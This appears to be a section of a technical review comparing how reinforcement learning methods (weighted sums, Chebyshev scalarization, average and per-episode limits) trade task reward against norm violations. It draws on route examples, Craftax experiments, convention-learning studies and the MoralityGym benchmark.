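One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the agent must permanently choose one route, all three are on the front, because each has either more reward or fewer violations than each of the others.

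Plotting the routes with violations on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis shows which ones a weighted sum can select. The convex hull of the points is the shape an elastic band would take if stretched around them. Its edge from A to C is straight and has a height of 6.67 at one violation, so B, at 6, lies inside the hull. For any weight, the highest weighted sum is at a corner of the hull or along a straight edge between two corners, so no weight selects B.

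*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that weighted sums can recover the whole front when it is convex, meaning that no point on it lies below a straight line between two others. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested a front that is not convex. In their game, a submarine collects one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away. Each treasure is a different compromise between value and time, and all ten are on the front.

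Q-learning agents trained with 11 different weights found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the furthest. An algorithm that keeps a set of possible outcomes for each action, instead of one weighted number, found nine of the ten treasures. The two extremes still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, a common score for the area that a set of solutions covers, so a designer who looked only at that score would not notice the eight missing compromises.

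Other formulas can reach the missing points. Chebyshev scalarization measures how far an option falls short of the best value on each objective and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the route problem, B falls 4 points short on reward and one violation short on norms. If a violation counts twice as much as a point, the largest weighted shortfalls are 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so the agent takes B. The agent takes B whenever a violation counts between 4/3 and 5 times as much as a point.

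This formula found only three treasures in the submarine game, and it found fewer solutions than the weighted sum in a second game with three objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried another nonlinear formula, which gives more weight to whichever objective is doing worst. No setting worked across its test environments. Mild settings behaved like a weighted sum, and strong ones made training unstable.

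### One violation per trip or one on average

If the agent may choose at random, taking A on a third of trips and C on the rest averages 6.67 points per trip, compared with 6 for B, and both average one violation per trip. A designer would normally report these averages, but no trip under the mixture matches them, because each has either three violations or none.

A limit on every trip rules out A and leaves B, which earns 0.67 points less reward. Whether to limit every trip or only the average depends on whether good trips can make up for bad ones. Singh and colleagues argue that an average is the right target for something like a power budget, where heavy use on one day and light use on the next cancel out. But good conduct on later trips does not make up for injuring someone.

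Averages can also make an agent look safer than it is. The KL agent with a weight of 2 averages 0.85 violations per trip, which is within an average limit of one, but it commits three violations on 17% of trips.

A common way to enforce an average limit is to let the trade-off weight adjust itself. After each round of training, the weight rises if violations exceeded the limit and falls if they stayed below it. Suppose the weight starts at 1.65 and moves by 0.1 for each violation above or below a limit of one:

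1. At 1.65 the agent takes A, which has two violations too many, so the weight rises to 1.85.
2. At 1.85 the agent takes C, which has one fewer than the limit, so the weight falls to 1.75.
3. At 1.75 the agent takes C again, the weight falls to 1.65, and the cycle repeats.

Over the whole cycle, the agent takes A a third of the time, which is the best policy under the average limit. But whenever training stops, the final agent either always takes A or always takes C. Fixing the weight at exactly 5/3 doesn't help, because every mixture of A and C is then worth 5, so training doesn't favor the right one.

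Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of this kind, where no weighted sum of the rewards produces the best policy within the limits. To fix this, they include the weight in what the agent observes and keep adjusting it while the agent is in use. This satisfies the limits on average, but individual episodes can still exceed them.

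*Saute RL* (2022) aims to enforce a limit in practically every episode. It keeps the agent informed of its remaining budget, so the agent can behave differently once the budget runs out.

### The same average, different worst episodes

In August 2026, Singh and colleagues compared average and per-episode methods in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes progressively better tools. They defined three norms:

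- The agent should not kill harmless creatures such as cows. They are easy food, but the agent can farm instead.
- It should not harvest more than eight units of wood in an episode.
- It should not kill a hostile creature from more than five tiles away.

They trained agents in four ways. The simplest subtracted 10 points for each violation, and in some versions ended the episode after the first or the fourth. Another used a weighted sum, with five different weights. A third adjusted the weight automatically to meet a limit on average violations. The last scored each episode as a whole:

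$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

$R$ is the game reward for the episode, $v$ is the number of violations and $k$ is the number allowed. The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 for positive inputs and close to 0 for negative ones. If one violation is allowed, an episode with one violation keeps 99.8% of its game reward, and an episode with two keeps 0.2%. Other episodes cannot make up for that loss. The agent also sees its running totals.

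All the agents had the same network and training settings, and each trained for a billion steps. The researchers repeated every run three times. They tested all the agents in a version of the game with no penalties and counted every violation over about 2,400 episodes for each setting.

Without any norm, the agent scored 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Agents that almost never killed one scored 5.2 to 6.2 points lower, or about 16%, whichever method the researchers used. As in the route problem, the game itself determined how many points an agent lost by complying fully.

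The methods also gave similar combinations of average reward and average violations when the researchers allowed some killing. They differed in their worst episodes:

| Method | Average score | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit of 0.5 on average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
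| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent scored about a point more than the other two and broke the norm nearly twice as often per step, so some of its bad episodes come from a looser setting. Another weighted-sum agent averaged 1.18 killings in its worst tenth of episodes but scored only 32.9. The per-episode agent did slightly better in its worst tenth and scored 1.3 points more than that agent, a gap not much larger than the uncertainty in these averages.

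The gap between the per-episode budget and the average limit is small for killing but large for wood. At a score of about 34.5, the agent with an average limit went more than one unit over the wood allowance in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the agent with a per-episode budget. In their worst tenth of episodes, the two agents averaged 3.73 and 1.14 violations, respectively. The wood result is less reliable because one of the training runs for that norm collapsed.

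The researchers gave one group of weighted-sum agents the same running totals that the per-episode agents saw. These agents did no better than ordinary weighted-sum agents with similar scores. The per-episode agents' improvement therefore came from scoring each episode separately, not from the extra information.

Singh and colleagues found no clear loss of reward from the per-episode guarantee. With a budget of one killing, the agent with the guarantee scored 2.9 points less than the agent without norms, and the agent with an average limit scored 2.7 points less. In the route problem, the guarantee lowered reward by 0.67 points. The results may differ because a long game offers many ways to use a single violation well, whereas the route problem offers only B. The margins of error, 1.1 and 1.7 points, are also wide enough to hide a small loss.

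Allowing more killings did not raise the score, which was 34.2 with a budget of one, 34.0 with two and 33.2 with four. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation lies in the first killing. But the agent without norms scored almost 4 points more than the agent allowed four killings. Agents lost nearly all reward for going one killing over the budget, which may also have kept them from using their budget.

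The study covers one game, and its norms are hand-written rules that a program can check exactly. It uses no demonstrations, so it cannot show how errors in a learned norm would affect the comparison.

### When norms cost nothing

Following a norm doesn't reduce task reward if the agent has no reason to break it. In Craftax, the agent without norms killed a hostile creature from a distance only about once in 70,000 steps, so all the methods did about equally well on that norm. A norm also reduces reward very little when the agent has many equally good ways to do its job, as the milk-fetching robot did.

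Following a norm can even raise task reward when other people expect the agent to follow it. Suppose each violation on routes A and B is a turn that other drivers don't expect, and each has a one-in-five chance of causing a crash that reduces the reward by 10 points. The expected reward then falls from 10 to 4 on A and from 6 to 4 on B. C becomes the best route even for an agent that ignores norms, and the only route on the Pareto front.

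In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) showed how an agent can miss this benefit. They trained groups of ten agents to reach goals on a grid without colliding. The agents earned 1 point for each goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Each group did well on its own, but an agent earned less when it was moved into a group with the opposite habit.

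The researchers then added a second term to the training objective that rewarded the agents for giving high probability to actions observed in the group they would join. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to lead training to the right convention. A policy cloned from those observations alone did badly. The observations only had to indicate which convention to follow, because the agents could learn to drive by trial and error.

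In another of their tests, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Both had to step on the stag at the same moment, so an agent that tried alone earned nothing. Agents trained only on reward did not learn to hunt together in any run. Agents that also learned from recordings of hunters often did, and they earned more than pairs that had trained together without recordings. The partners in all these tests were trained programs, so the results show that conventions matter among such agents but don't measure how much people would reward an agent for following theirs.

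Driving among recorded human traffic is closer to a test with people. Cornelisse and colleagues found that an anchor learned from 30 minutes of data reduced collisions in this setting without lowering the share of clean trips. When cars drove among copies of themselves, the anchor reduced collisions from 1.0% to 0.2% of cases.

The quality of the data still matters. With an anchor learned from only 10 minutes of driving, the share of clean trips among recorded traffic fell from 96.7% to 94.1%. A norm that would otherwise help can reduce task reward if the agent learns it badly.

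### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would give every method the same task, norms, demonstrations and tuning effort. Each condition is harder to meet than it looks.

Some methods need more than the demonstrations. Constraint inference, for example, also needs the demonstrators' task reward, so a study should state what extra information each method received. It should also run each method once with the true norms, as the Jiminy Cricket paper did for its artificial conscience. Comparing that run with the one using learned norms separates the task reward lost by learning the norm badly from the task reward lost by combining it badly.

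Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for each method. A weighted sum tuned over twenty weights will usually look better than a KL penalty left at its default. The study should report the whole range of results, because a single weight gives only one point on the Pareto front. Ghasemi and Crowley criticize the experiment with a virtue prior for not reporting this range. They add that choosing one policy from the front is still an open decision when the objectives have no common scale. A comparison can still show which method earns more task reward at the same number of violations, and how those violations are spread over episodes.

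The program that counts violations should also be separate from the signal used to train the agent. Otherwise the test favours whichever method learned from that signal most directly.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons on shared tasks, with 98 grid-world problems modelled on the trolley problem. An agent earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 if it comes to harm. The norms are ranked, so that, for example, the norm against harming people comes above the one against harming animals, which comes above the one against harming robots. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the agent follows the ranking. The top norm dominates this score, and in one example with two norms it counts 200 times as much as the second.

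The researchers compared four kinds of agent with one that acted at random. The table gives the range of scores across the 14 reported combinations of scenario and ranking.

| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Self-adjusting weight, limit of zero | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Constrained policy optimization, limit of zero | 0.47 | 0.91 |
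| Random actions | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Constrained policy optimization restricts each training update to a small step that it predicts will keep violations within the limit. The weighted penalty scored highest in all 14 cases. The agent with a self-adjusting weight did worse than random actions in 13 of them, which suggests a failure of training more than a flaw in the rule.

Several choices favoured the weighted penalty. The penalty uses the same norm weights as the score, so the agent was trained on nearly the same quantity it was later scored on. In a dilemma where somebody comes to harm whatever the agent does, a limit of zero may be impossible to meet. The researchers tried only one penalty weight, 50, and ran the other two methods from a different software library, mostly at default settings. Their results tables contain scores for following norms but not the task reward, so they cannot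 show how much reward the agents lost by complying. All the norms were hand-written.

Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work published up to the start of 2024 and found that teams shared very few test settings and that systematic benchmarking remained an open problem. Two of the papers they reviewed used a version of Pac-Man in which the agent should not eat ghosts, which is about as close as separate teams came to a common test of this kind.

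Later studies meet some of the conditions. Singh and colleagues used one game, one set of norms and similar tuning for all four methods, but did not use demonstrations. The MACHIAVELLI comparison of a blended agent with one trained with a conscience used the same games for both, but both relied on classifiers trained on labelled text. No published study appears to have measured task reward and violations for an orchestrator, a learned norm reward, an anchor policy and a method that adjusts the finished agent, all using the same human demonstrations.
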